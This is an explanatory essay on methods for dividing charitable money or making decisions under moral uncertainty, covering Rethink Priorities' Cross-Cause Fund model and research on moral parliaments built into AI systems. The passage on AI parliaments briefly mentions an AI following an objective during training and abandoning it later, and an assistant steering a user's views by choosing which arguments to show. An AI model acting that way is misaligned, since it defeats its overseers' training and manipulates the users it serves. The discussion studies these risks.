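Counting farmed animals cuts Heifer's score by 56%, from 826 to 366, and moves it from third place to last. The other three charities' scores fall by 8–10%. Animals don't swamp the results here, since every charity scores above zero even under the farmed-animal worldview. None of the four charities exists to help animals, so the exercise only tests whether effects on animals count against helping people.

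When every delegate uses GiveWell's weights, MEC gives Heifer about 18% of the budget. When Rethink Priorities added an equal number of farmed-animal delegates, Heifer's share fell by similar amounts under MEC and in the marketplace, and by more under maximin. By the square-root formula, the new shares would be about 11% under MEC, 11–12% in the marketplace and 5% under maximin. The drop from 18% to 11% comes from the change in the weight on animals, while the gap between 11% and 5% comes from the choice of method. As in the species exercise, maximin favors the worldview with the lower scores, here the farmed-animal one.

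How a worldview expresses its priorities can matter more than whether it counts animals. When all five worldviews have equal seats, the same formula gives Heifer 34% of the budget under MEC, largely because the income-focused worldview's scores are so high. That worldview could express the same priorities by dividing the weights on death and disability by ten instead of multiplying the weight on income. All its scores would then be a tenth as large, and Heifer's share under MEC would fall to 10%. Heifer gets 23% in the marketplace either way.

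### Davis's tests across causes

In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025), Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, used the original tool to see how much the choice of method matters across causes. He chose three projects each from global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. In one set of runs he gave equal credence to every moral theory in the tool. In others he left out Nietzscheanism, included only consequentialist theories, or gave more credence to popular theories.

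Any of the three causes could receive at least 75% of the money, and in some cases nearly all of it, depending on the method used with the same theories, credences and facts. Davis concludes that the choice of method may matter more than the choice of moral theory, particularly for someone with low credence in many theories. Changing the inputs also had large effects. A little risk aversion could dramatically change the results, and tended to favor global health and animals over catastrophic risks.

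Davis then added a tenth project, which would reduce the worst practices in pest management, just to see what would happen. In the runs with only consequentialist theories, the Borda result changed substantially, while the other methods' results changed only slightly. An added project can also shift money toward a project that was already on the list.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose 55% of delegates care only about humans and 45% put animals first, and they are choosing between malaria nets and hen campaigns. Nets win the Borda count by 0.1 to −0.1. Now add a pest-management project, which the human-centric delegates consider as worthless as the hen campaigns, and which the others rank between hens and nets. The new scores are:

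- Malaria nets: 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−2) = 0.2
- Hen campaigns: 0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × 2 = 0.35
- Pest management: 0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × 0 = −0.55

Hens now win, although no delegate has changed their mind about hens or nets. The list is an input, but changing it affects the result this much only because of the method.

Davis argues that these results affect even someone who is confident in a particular method, because the methods leave a lot open. For example, approval voting needs a threshold, and there is no natural reason to choose 80%. MEC has to deal with theories with inflated stakes. Suppose a donor has 10% credence in contractualism, which judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and 0.1% credence in a version that makes the same recommendations but on which 100,000 times as much is at stake. Under MEC, the inflated version counts for 1,000 times as much as the ordinary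 one.

Inflated stakes can work against animals as well as for them. If the donor in the three-view example had 0.1% credence in a view on which a dollar for nets is worth 2 million, that view would add 2,000 to the expected value of nets, which is twice the score of shrimp welfare.

Davis also argues that the evidence for any one method is weak. Philosophers have studied the problem in depth only since about 2000, and he thinks even a compelling argument for MEC is weaker evidence than a single randomized trial. He believes someone uncertain about both theories and methods would probably not strongly favor any of the three causes, and he sees this as a reason to diversify.

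The range of results is a limited guide to real choices. Rethink Priorities designed the projects to bring out differences between worldviews, so the methods might disagree less about real projects. Giving equal credence to every theory in the tool also makes the result depend on which theories its designers included. An extreme result is a reason for doubt only if the method that produced it is plausible. Even so, the tests show that a donor can't decide how to divide money between humans and animals just by specifying credences and estimating how much good each project does.

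Someone with no moral uncertainty can still be unsure which causes to support. In a comment on the forum version of Davis's article, Vasco Grilo wrote that he gives 100% weight to a utilitarian theory on which only pleasure and pain matter, but is still very unsure which projects are best. Using Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges as a starting point, he estimated that GiveWell's top charities affect the welfare of soil nematodes, mites and springtails 87,600 times as much as they affect human welfare. He put the chance that these animals' lives are bad overall at only 55–59%, so he could not tell whether saving human lives was beneficial or harmful.

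Like Heiyau's parliament, Grilo's would have a single party, so none of the tool's methods would keep soil animals from swamping human health. A human-centric bucket would prevent this because its standard gives no weight to soil animals, but someone with no credence in the human-centric view has no reason to fund one. Donors with credence in several views still have to choose a method or combine several methods, as the Cross-Cause Fund of 2026 does.

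## Averaging several methods in the Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities opened the Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026 for donors who want to support several causes but don't have time to compare them. It pools their donations and passes the money on to other charitable funds. Rethink Priorities (2026), in *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, listed eight:

- Global health: GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund
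- Animal welfare: the EA Animal Welfare Fund, and two funds from the grantmaker the Navigation Fund, one for farmed animals in general and one for cage-free campaigns
- Global catastrophic risks: Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy's funds for nuclear weapons policy and AI

Effective altruist funders usually divide their money among causes first, then look for the best grants within each. Rethink Priorities objects that programs within a cause differ enormously, and that the best split depends on the size of the budget, because the best opportunities get funded first. Its model therefore compares the eight funds directly, under many worldviews at once.

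### Scoring each fund

Researchers first estimate what each fund achieves in its own units, such as years of chicken suffering averted. These estimates involve a lot of judgment, as Laura Duffy's explanation of the figure for cage-free campaigns shows. In a comment on Rethink Priorities' report of its first distribution, she wrote that she started with two estimates for The Humane League. Animal Charity Evaluators put it at 11 hens per dollar, with a range of 2 to 44, and the group's own figure was 2 hens per dollar for 2015 to 2024. She multiplied the second by 6 to 15 to account for campaigns bringing reforms forward, then cut it by 70% because another dollar probably does less good than past dollars did on average. Giving the two estimates equal weight produced 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. Vasco Grilo replied that the Animal Charity Evaluators estimate is also an average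 and probably needs a discount too.

The model then scores each fund under 14 worldviews. Each worldview has its own moral weights, its own attitude to risk, and a discount for each of six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away. Since the launch, Rethink Priorities has also given each worldview a separate probability that each kind of animal has moral status, so that a risk-averse worldview can treat doubt about sentience as a gamble. For a single kind of effect, the score is

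moral weight × Σₜ (effect in period t × discount for period t)

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* applies this to a worldview that counts only humans, now and in the future. GiveWell's fund scores about 20,000. Sentinel Bio scores 1.12 × 10³¹, because preventing extinction would allow a vast number of future people to live.

A different attitude to risk can reverse this result. According to Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*, one risk profile fully counts outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, then lowers the weight to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th. Without the rare, enormous successes, Sentinel Bio's score drops to −5.18 × 10²⁹, while GiveWell's barely changes.

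### Combining the worldviews

Suppose a donor with $10 million has 80% credence in this skeptical worldview and 20% in the risk-neutral one. If each worldview controls a share of the money equal to its credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million, just as with buckets. Under MEC (maximizing expected choiceworthiness), Sentinel Bio gets everything, with a score of

0.2 × 1.12 × 10³¹ − 0.8 × 5.18 × 10²⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰

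Future people swamp present ones here, just as shrimp swamp humans in the three-view example. GiveWell wins only if credence in the risk-neutral worldview falls below about 4.4%, and even then it wins because Sentinel Bio's work is an enormous harm under the skeptical worldview.

Rethink Priorities does not choose between these methods. Each method separately divides an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, the model lowers the scores of the funds that received money, to reflect diminishing returns. A fund's final share is an average of the shares that the methods give it, weighted by credence in each method:

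Final share = Σₘ C(m) × share under method m

Rethink Priorities used nine methods at launch, but by November 2026 the methodology described only six. The methodology does not identify the three missing methods or explain their removal, though Rethink Priorities keeps a separate log of changes to the model. If all the methods had equal credence, removing three would raise each remaining method's influence from 11% to 17%.

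The unit of measurement has changed too. At launch, every worldview gave a year of human life a weight of 1. The later Rethink Priorities methodology instead gives that weight to averting a year lived with disability. A worldview that values averting a year of disability half as much as a year of life would need to double its other weights to keep the same priorities. That would double its influence under MEC, but not under Nash bargaining or when each worldview spends its own share.

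### The recommended split

Rethink Priorities publishes its default credences, animal weights and probabilities of moral status in a spreadsheet. In the comments on the launch post, a reader cited the model's 60% credence in consequentialism, and Duffy said that five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the credence, ignore effects more than 100 years away. Her colleague Marcus Davis said the model cut the value of work outside AI safety by 40%, because AI could cause a catastrophe or make that work obsolete. He chose the figure after informally asking several people.

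The walkthrough uses illustrative animal weights rather than the fund's defaults: 0.4 for chickens, 0.3 for fish, 0.1 for shrimp and 0.05 for other invertebrates. In that example, worldviews with these weights have 40% of the credence and direct $40 million of a $100 million budget to animals, including $20 million to cage-free campaigns.

At launch, the fund's recommended split gave about 46% to animal welfare, including 13% to the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Open Philanthropy gave animals an average of 17% of just its near-term funding. Rethink Priorities has kept updating the split, and its *Frequently asked questions* still describes the animal share as relatively large. It attributes this to the number of animals, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than those of catastrophic risk work. The share is not larger partly because some worldviews favor future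 people or give animals little weight, and partly because animal funds can use less money effectively than global health funds can. This limit would ease if animal charities grew.

One commenter doubted that 46% made sense when AI might soon make current animal projects pointless. Davis replied that raising the discount from 40% to 90% would not send much more money to AI safety, and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear policy. AI safety may gain little because the walkthrough's skeptical worldview gives the AI fund a negative score, so GiveWell would still score higher if its work were worth only a tenth as much.

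Webster says in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution exceeded $700,000 and followed the recommended split. That is less than 0.4% of the assumed $200 million, and less than a single $2 million step. Rethink Priorities argues that each gift is part of the giving of a "megadonor", whose total giving determines the best split. The assumed budget matters because larger budgets lead to more diversification. In the walkthrough, the risk-neutral worldview gives all of a $10 million budget to Sentinel Bio, but puts 40% of a $100 million budget into nuclear policy.

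### Tiny weights and soil animals

Donors can enter their own views in the Donor Compass, an online quiz that runs the same model. Grilo objected that the quiz had no option between giving animals no weight and giving shrimp 0.1% of a human's. He considers zero unreasonable because it requires certainty that animals are not sentient, but he and several others think the right figure for shrimp is far below 0.1%.

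Grilo proposed basing the weights on neuron counts. A shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a human, and users could raise this ratio to any power from 0 to 2. A power of 0.5 gives the quiz's 0.1%, while a power of 1 gives a millionth. This difference is enough to change a donor's choice. A shrimp program that does 2,000 times as much good per dollar as malaria nets with a power of 0.5 would do only twice as much with a power of 1.

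Davis replied that the quiz was deliberately simple and that people with detailed views should use the advanced mode. The gap doesn't affect the fund's own split, which uses the 14 default worldviews. But Rethink Priorities acknowledges that small changes in the weights given to invertebrates can also substantially change the fund's animal allocation.

Grilo also objected that the model leaves out soil animals. Hens in different housing need different amounts of feed, and growing feed changes how land is used. He estimated that cage-free campaigns affect the welfare of soil ants and termites much more than that of hens, but he did not know whether the effect was good or bad. On Rethink Priorities' launch post, Duffy replied that the model did not yet include indirect effects, and that the team had no framework for estimating them consistently across all the funds.

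Grilo pointed out that the model includes effects more than 500 years away, which are also very uncertain. Duffy thought the cases differed because researchers have developed ways to model extinction risk and broadly agree that reducing it is good, whereas even the direction of the effects on soil animals is unknown. That is a reason to treat them differently, but people can agree that reducing extinction risk is good and still doubt that a particular grant reduces it. The skeptical worldview's negative score for Sentinel Bio depends on this doubt.

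If soil animals are included, the hen campaigns could score worse than doing nothing under a risk-averse worldview. Suppose a campaign is equally likely to raise or lower total welfare by 1 unit. Under one of the model's risk profiles, harm counts five times as much as benefit, so the campaign would score 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

The right choice is less clear for someone who only wants to avoid the worst possible state of the world. Grilo first argued that they should also prefer inaction, because a campaign could make a bad world even worse. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, replied that the same reasoning could equally favor the campaign if one took the world with the campaign as the starting point and treated inaction as the gamble. Grilo agreed that both arguments were mistaken, because each assumed that a campaign's effect was independent of how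 good the world would otherwise be.

No aggregation method would reliably keep soil animals from dominating. Effects on them would enter the scores before the worldviews were combined, and every worldview that gave ants substantial weight would have to count those effects, even when judging global health programs. Rethink Priorities prevents swamping before aggregation by leaving these effects out. Davis said he wanted to add indirect effects without letting deeply uncertain ones determine every result, but any rule for doing that would need a justification.

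### The makeup of the research team

Another commenter, Nick Laing, worried that the model required perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions from a team that leaned toward animal welfare and catastrophic risks. He had asked the chatbot Claude to classify the researchers by their past work. By its count, half had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. He also noted that Davis had once helped manage the EA Animal Welfare Fund.

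Davis replied that Laing had the wrong list of people. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and Davis himself had started a global health charity. He said he considered no organization in effective altruism, including his own, unbiased on this question. He added that some people in each of the three causes had complained to him that the team was too friendly to another cause. He asked critics to identify specific wrong inputs.

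Laing had taken the list from a team page linked from the fund's website. Rethink Priorities says the project team comes mostly from two of its research groups, including the one on that page. A count of researchers' backgrounds is weak evidence of bias in any particular number. But checking specific inputs works better for hens per dollar, which outsiders can compare with data, than for credences in aggregation methods. Davis said the choice of methods was his own.

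### What averaging achieves

Davis's tests with the 2024 Moral Parliament Tool showed that changing the method could move most of the money from one cause to another. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one method. The three-view example illustrates this with four methods: MEC, the three buckets, Nash bargaining with nothing spent if the parties disagree, and the Borda count. MEC gives the whole budget to shrimp, the Borda count gives it all to nets, and the other two divide it roughly 50–30–20. The table shows the average division of $100 when the donor splits any credence not given to MEC equally among the other three methods.

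| Credence in MEC | Nets | Hens | Shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60.2 | $18.0 | $21.8 |
| 25% | $50.1 | $15.0 | $34.9 |
| 50% | $33.4 | $10.0 | $56.6 |

Averaging gives each method a share of the budget in proportion to the credence placed in it. With 10% credence in MEC, MEC determines the allocation of only $10, however large the stakes are claimed to be. If shrimp welfare were worth ten times as much on the shrimp-inclusive view, the table would barely change.

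The result still depends on which methods the donor includes. Buckets and Nash bargaining give almost the same answer here, so counting them separately gives that answer extra weight unless the donor divides one credence between them. Averaging also doesn't allow trades between methods, so the donor could fund both fertility treatment and contraception.

### What sets the credences in the methods

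Instead of choosing one method, the donor must now decide how much credence to give each, and the table shows that this decision can more than double the money for shrimp. Rethink Priorities advises against giving any single method more than half the credence. It favors bargaining methods. It also reviewed the literature and commissioned a report from Harry Lloyd, who developed the property rights approach. But if the evidence for any one method is as weak as Davis argues, it can't support precise credences.

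Averaging is also a method. It gives each method it combines control of a share of the budget, just as buckets give each worldview a share. Someone who doubts that credence should determine how much money a worldview controls has the same reason to doubt that it should determine a method's share. They could instead follow the most credible method, or apply MEC to the methods, which would require comparing how much is at stake according to each one.

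A donor who is unsure how to combine the methods could average again, but the answer may keep changing. Suppose the donor has 40% credence in MEC and 20% in each of the other three methods. Averaging gives shrimp about $48, while following MEC alone, the method the donor finds most credible, gives them $100. A donor evenly split between these two approaches could average the results and give shrimp $74, but would then need a reason to average at this level too.

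A fund has to settle on one allocation, and Rethink Priorities acknowledges that many nearby allocations are probably just as defensible as its own. But it favors bargaining partly because bargaining prevents one extreme view from taking over the budget. The credences therefore already reflect a judgment that swamping is a mistake. A donor who thinks the numbers should determine the allocation would give MEC more credence and send more money to whatever has the highest expected value.

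## Building moral parliaments into AI systems

The staff of the Cross-Cause Fund can look at an odd result and go back to check the inputs. An AI system that makes moral choices by one of these methods needs all the inputs in place before it acts:

- a list of moral views
- a credence in each view
- a way to score or rank the available actions on each view
- an aggregation method

Researchers have built working versions of each part, mostly in small experiments. Designers of early systems entered the scores by hand, while many newer systems get them from language models.

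### Agents trained on trolley problems

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Each moral theory had its own rewards. The agents moved around a small grid where a runaway trolley would hit several people unless the agent stood on a switch that diverted it toward one bystander. The utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, while the deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counted only those harmed by the agent's intervention.

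In the first method, Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes for a whole run. At every step, the theories spend votes for or against the possible actions. The agent multiplies the votes by its credences and takes the action with the highest total. Training aims for an equilibrium, in which no theory could do better by voting differently. (The method takes its name from this equilibrium, and has nothing to do with the Nash bargaining rule.)

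One of Nash voting's two flaws was that it ignored the stakes when there was only one trolley. Each theory cast all its votes for its favorite action, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. The stakes began to matter when the agent faced two trolleys in a row and each theory had one budget of votes for both, because the theories saved votes if the first trolley threatened few people. In the earlier charity example, too, delegates could respond to stakes only because they had more than one decision to make.

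The other flaw was a failure to compromise. In one version, the switch diverted the trolley toward two people instead of one, and the agent could also stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track. The table gives the scores, where X is the number of people on the main track.

| | Push the man | Use the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

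The switch is a reasonable compromise if X is large, but agents using Nash voting almost never chose it. They took the option favored by whichever theory had more credence. They did sometimes compromise when the theories were trained without information about which opponent they faced, which prevented tactical voting.

The second method, variance voting, applies variance normalization to each theory's scores and prevents tactical voting. Under this method, the agent chose the switch when the credences were close, and the utilitarian theory got more weight as X rose. The weight depended on X because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged each theory's variance over all the situations the agent encountered. This is close to the broad approach to normalization, which is hard to apply to a donor's real choices but manageable in a grid with few situations.

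Variance voting failed when the agent also had a "doomsday" action worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. Neither theory would ever recommend this action, but adding it changed the agent's decision about the trolley in many cases. Suppose ten people are on the main track, one is on the side track, and the agent normalizes over this decision alone. Without the doomsday action, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. With it, the threshold rises to about 77%. Nash voting did not have this problem.

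Ecoffet and Lehman did not recommend one method over the other. They worried that under Nash voting, a theory might steer the agent into situations where a rival theory has a lot at stake, so that the rival uses up its votes, but they did not test this.

### Discarding extreme scores

Neither voting method lets a theory gain influence just by multiplying all its scores. Another approach leaves the scores unchanged but ignores the most extreme ones. Szabo, Such and colleagues illustrate it in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two burning rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person. The left room has a 50% chance of containing four people, so entering it would save two on average. The robot's deontological theory gives it a near-absolute duty to the person it can see.

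| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontological | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | | **−100.99** | **−11.98** |

Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), the robot goes right, although it is 99% confident in a theory that favors going left.

Szabo and colleagues use the case to define fanaticism formally. A method is fanatical at level k if, whatever theories and actions the agent starts with, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most k that would override all the others and determine the ranking. They prove that MEC is fanatical at every level, however small. So is maximin, which ignores credences.

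They propose two replacements. The trimmed mean leaves out the theories that score an action highest and lowest, up to a share k of the total credence at each end, and adds up the rest as MEC does. It prevents fanaticism up to level k but not above it. The highest median picks the action with the best middle score, with each theory weighted by its credence, and is never fanatical. The robot goes left under the highest median and under a trimmed mean that drops 10% at each end.

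In the three-view example, the shrimp-inclusive view has a credence of 0.2. Trimming less than 20% therefore changes nothing, and shrimp welfare wins with its full score of 1,000. Trimming 20% or more removes the 5,000, so shrimp welfare scores zero and hens get the whole budget. Hens also win under the median. The human-centric view has exactly half the credence, so the median score for hens falls midway between 0 and 100, at 50. If that view had slightly more than half the credence, the median for hens would be 0 and nets would get the whole budget.

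Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They suspect that a moderate amount of trimming is best, because under the median a theory with more than half the credence determines the choice, however much is at stake according to the other theories. Both rules also require the theories to share a scale. The case for the rules rests on proofs and an imagined robot, and includes no tests on a trained system.

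### Credences that depend on the action

In *Accounting for Context*, Jazon Szabo and Sanjay Modgil, two members of the same group, return to the robot and argue that an AI should not apply the same credences in every situation. Surveys usually ask people about simplified dilemmas, where the consequences are known. A small robot in a burning building can't forecast consequences well, so it should rely less on theories that depend on forecasts. For each action, Szabo and Modgil multiply each theory's credence by a reliability factor between 0 and 1, then rescale the credences to add up to 1.

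In their example, the left room now contains scarce insulin that many diabetics may need during a blockade, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, under which it calculates the consequences of every act, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, under which it follows rules where it has them and calculates otherwise. They assign a reliability of 0.1 to calculations and 1 to two-level utilitarianism's rule about saving the patient.

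| | Left: credence | Left: score | Right: credence | Right: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | | **2.2** | | **2.61** |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the robot goes right. With the original credences for both rooms, the right room would have scored only 1.2.

The general proof uses the same mechanism. Suppose every theory ranks one action above another, but one theory scores the worse action higher than a second theory scores the better one. In this example, two-level utilitarianism gives the right room 3 and act utilitarianism gives the left room 1. A suitable context can then put nearly all the credence on the first theory when the agent judges the worse action, and nearly all of it on the second when the agent judges the better one.

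Szabo and Modgil don't think this is a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their version of a well-known case at Berkeley, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. The comparison seems to weaken their case, since the usual lesson from Berkeley is that the overall figure was misleading. The robot's doubts about its forecasts are also doubts about facts, so it could make its forecasts more cautious without changing its moral credences.

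Adjusting credences this way doesn't prevent swamping either. Suppose the donor in the three-view example distrusts the evidence on shrimp programs and gives the shrimp-inclusive view a reliability of 0.1 on those programs. The view's adjusted credence for them falls from 0.2 to about 0.024, but shrimp welfare still scores about 122, against 50 for hens. Hens would score higher only if the reliability were below about 0.04.

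### Parliaments of language models

Some AI safety researchers have proposed an automated moral parliament as an objective for powerful AI systems. An AI might simulate one with 40% utilitarian delegates, 30% Kantians and 30% virtue ethicists. If the utilitarians wanted to replace humans with happier digital minds, the Kantians would refuse. The two groups might instead agree that humans stay and the AI does as much as it can for their well-being, which each group would prefer to the other getting everything it wants. Supporters think a parliament would make catastrophe less likely but not rule it out. An AI could follow any objective during training and abandon it later, so supporters would combine a parliament with other safeguards.

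Language models can supply the scores that such a parliament needs. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained three models, one each on utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics examples, and combined their scores by variance normalization, with equal credences. The combined system agreed with commonsense judgments 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5–77.1% for the separate models. Three doctoral students in philosophy also judged it on 16 pairs of actions. Its answers matched their views on 14 pairs, while the answers of Delphi, a model trained directly on commonsense judgments, matched on 13. Most of the students thought neither system would help someone think through a moral problem, because neither gave reasons.

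Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed a more elaborate system that also writes the proposals. Each delegate consists of three models:

1. A generator writes an answer that fits the delegate's theory.
2. A modifier revises the other delegates' answers in turn, so that each answer passes through every other delegate.
3. An evaluator scores all the finished answers from 0 to 1 by the delegate's theory.

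The system multiplies the scores by the credences and chooses the answer with the highest total. The cap of 1 prevents swamping, but it also keeps a delegate from expressing how much is at stake.

Modifiers would learn to compromise through their rewards. Each is rewarded when its version scores well with its own evaluator and with all the evaluators together, and it gets a bonus if its version ranks first. It gets the full bonus only if its own evaluator also approves, so that it doesn't abandon its theory to win. These rewards could replace the imaginary lottery in Newberry and Ord's parliament, which works only if the delegates believe it will take place. The lottery might fail with language models because their training data could include text explaining that it never does.

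Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers that people had scored under each of three theories, then asked them to score 20 more. The total squared error was 57% lower on average than when the same models gave one score for all three theories. That comparison is biased toward the parliament, because a single number can't match three different ones. The evaluators were still typically off by 0.22 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily reverse a close vote.

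*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny 2025) describes a system in which language models play characters who debate and vote. Two panels of six discussed how to allocate scarce ventilators. The second panel kept four characters from the first but replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist with a Kantian and a legal adviser. Both panels reached the same conclusion by different arguments, and the new members led the other four to change their final positions. In a parliament for animals and humans, replacing a second human-centric delegate with an animal-inclusive one might likewise change how the others vote, though the decision could stay the same.

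Discussion can itself change models' moral judgments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models discussed a moral dilemma until they agreed on how acceptable a decision was, then rated it privately from 1 to 7. Groups gave more utilitarian judgments than single models. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that the rules of the debate also affect the judgments. If discussion shifts the verdict toward one theory, that theory has more influence than its credence gives it.

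Training the delegates to argue better may not help. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a small language model to argue about dilemmas from a given ethical framework, rewarding whichever of its competing arguments the model itself judged best. A logic program first checked that the duties in each dilemma conflicted, so the model could not win with an easy compromise. The model's decisions became more consistent, but its moral judgment didn't improve.

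*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) replaces theories with the individuals a decision affects, each of whom can give reasons for or against it. In principle, a hen could be one of them if someone gave reasons on her behalf. The framework produces a verdict in one step and does not yet model negotiation.

### Whether animals had a delegate

Ecoffet and Lehman mention a robot vacuum cleaner that harms a cat, but their agents had no theory that counted animals. Ouwerx and colleagues suggest "animal welfare" as a delegate in a parliament on farm policy, alongside sustainability and food security, but they did not build it. The three delegates they did build, like Takeshita and colleagues' three models, represented general moral theories.

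Whether a utilitarian delegate represents animals depends on its training examples, even though most utilitarians count the welfare of all sentient beings. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that their system's utilitarian examples leave out other sentient beings, because the people who wrote them rated how pleasant a situation was for the person described in it. A model trained this way could rate a cheap chicken dinner highly, with no weight given to the chicken's welfare.

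Ouwerx and colleagues' example scores raise the same problem. The answer that humans may ethically eat meat despite the suffering of animals scored 0.7 under utilitarianism, 0.5 under virtue ethics and 0.4 under deontology. Someone who gave 100 farmed hens as much weight as one person would probably have chosen a much lower utilitarian score. A parliament with these delegates could have a utilitarian majority and still be close to the human-centric view.

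AI developers' published rules for their models are less specific than any of these designs. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants the model to hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting a fixed framework. The constitution lists the interests of non-human beings that matter morally among the values Claude should weigh, but it gives no credences, moral weights or voting rule. OpenAI's Model Spec instructs models to describe the significant views fairly when people disagree, which means a minority view can be heard but has no fixed influence over what a model does.

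### Dividing resources and giving one answer

An AI that manages a budget or allocates computing time can use any of the methods for donors. If it had 1,000 hours for research and used the credences from the three-view example, it could spend 500 on problems that matter under the human-centric view, 300 on hens and 200 on shrimp.

Many decisions can't be divided like this. Suppose a regional government asks an AI whether to approve a shrimp farm, and rejecting it is better only under the shrimp-inclusive view, which has 20% credence. A vote would approve the farm by 80 to 20. A lottery would reject it one time in five, which protects the minority view but would be hard to explain to the applicant. The AI could also follow a side constraint, a rule that excludes some options whatever their total score, such as never recommending a plan that is gravely wrong under any view with at least 10%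 credence. But that would give the shrimp-inclusive view a veto, and two such views could together rule out every option. The best answer may be a new proposal, such as approving the farm if it stuns the shrimp before slaughter.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested which indivisible proposals people consider good compromises. Participants chose among three health policies that affected three equal groups. In one case, one policy saved two of the groups $101 per medical visit and the third $1, while another saved all three $51. The first policy has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201) and so is the better choice under the Nash rule. When the sum and the product favored different policies, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% the sum. When charts illustrated the numbers, the share matching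 the product rose to between 67% and 76%.

GPT-4 also preferred the product. But in the simpler set of cases, when both rules favored the same policy, it often did no better than chance at choosing that policy, so it was probably not following either rule reliably. Moore and colleagues also estimated that the two rules disagree in 15% of cases in a large collection of everyday dilemmas, but in under 1% of cases from a survey about self-driving cars. The study's participants were compromising between groups of people. The researchers suggest the same approach could apply to one person who wants a burger but worries about animal welfare, though they didn't test this.

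A developer who wants a lottery has to build one deliberately, because the randomness in a language model's word choice can't be relied on to produce each view's answer in proportion to its support. In *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, models discussed the competing values in medical dilemmas but made nearly the same decision every time, while a panel of physicians was divided. If millions of people consult one model, a view with 20% credence might never prevail, even though some human advisers would hold it. A built-in lottery would restore that variety, but people with the same question would get different answers.

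In a conversation, an assistant can explain that the farm would create jobs and that shrimp may suffer, and leave the choice to the user. When it is acting alone, it has to choose whether to place the order or cancel it.

### Who sets the views and credences

Most of these systems take their credences from the designer or from a survey. Takeshita and colleagues used a survey of philosophers in which 32% supported consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics, and they treated these shares as equal. We can infer little about the philosophers' views on animals from these figures, since a supporter of any of the three theories can give hens moral weight or none. A survey for a parliament on animals and humans would have to include direct questions about which animals matter and how much.

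Surveying the public has a similar appeal. According to TU Delft, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus modeled moral uncertainty for an AI in charge of transport policy. They used a latent class choice model, which sorts people into groups by their choices. The size of each group can then serve as a credence. Szabo and colleagues also treat credence in a theory as the share of a society that supports it, because people are unlikely to accept a robot that ignores what most of them believe.

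But a view's popularity is different from the probability that it is right. If 95% of people held the human-centric view, a parliament based on a survey would give the other views 5% of the seats, even if the evidence that hens suffer were overwhelming. Animals can't answer the survey, so they depend on the people who care about them. A developer could use the public's credences for questions of value and scientists' estimates for questions of sentience, though the two kinds of question are hard to separate.

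*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) leaves the choice of moral theories to the stakeholders who must approve a system before its release, such as owners, regulators and the people it affects. They can rank the theories, with ties allowed, instead of giving each a number. A ranking is easier to agree on, but a lower-ranked theory matters only when the theories above it rate the options equally. If regulators ranked human welfare above animal welfare, the AI would allow any amount of suffering among hens to prevent a trivial harm to a person.

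An assistant could also learn its credences from the user. Szabo and Modgil imagine Sally, who is choosing between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote and leans toward Malaga because of its smaller carbon footprint. Her assistant reminds her that she has previously prioritized good-value hotels, which favors Lanzarote. She replies that sustainability matters more on this trip, and the assistant remembers her answer for next time. This respects her judgment, but the assistant also chooses which arguments to show her, so it can influence the credences it will later follow.

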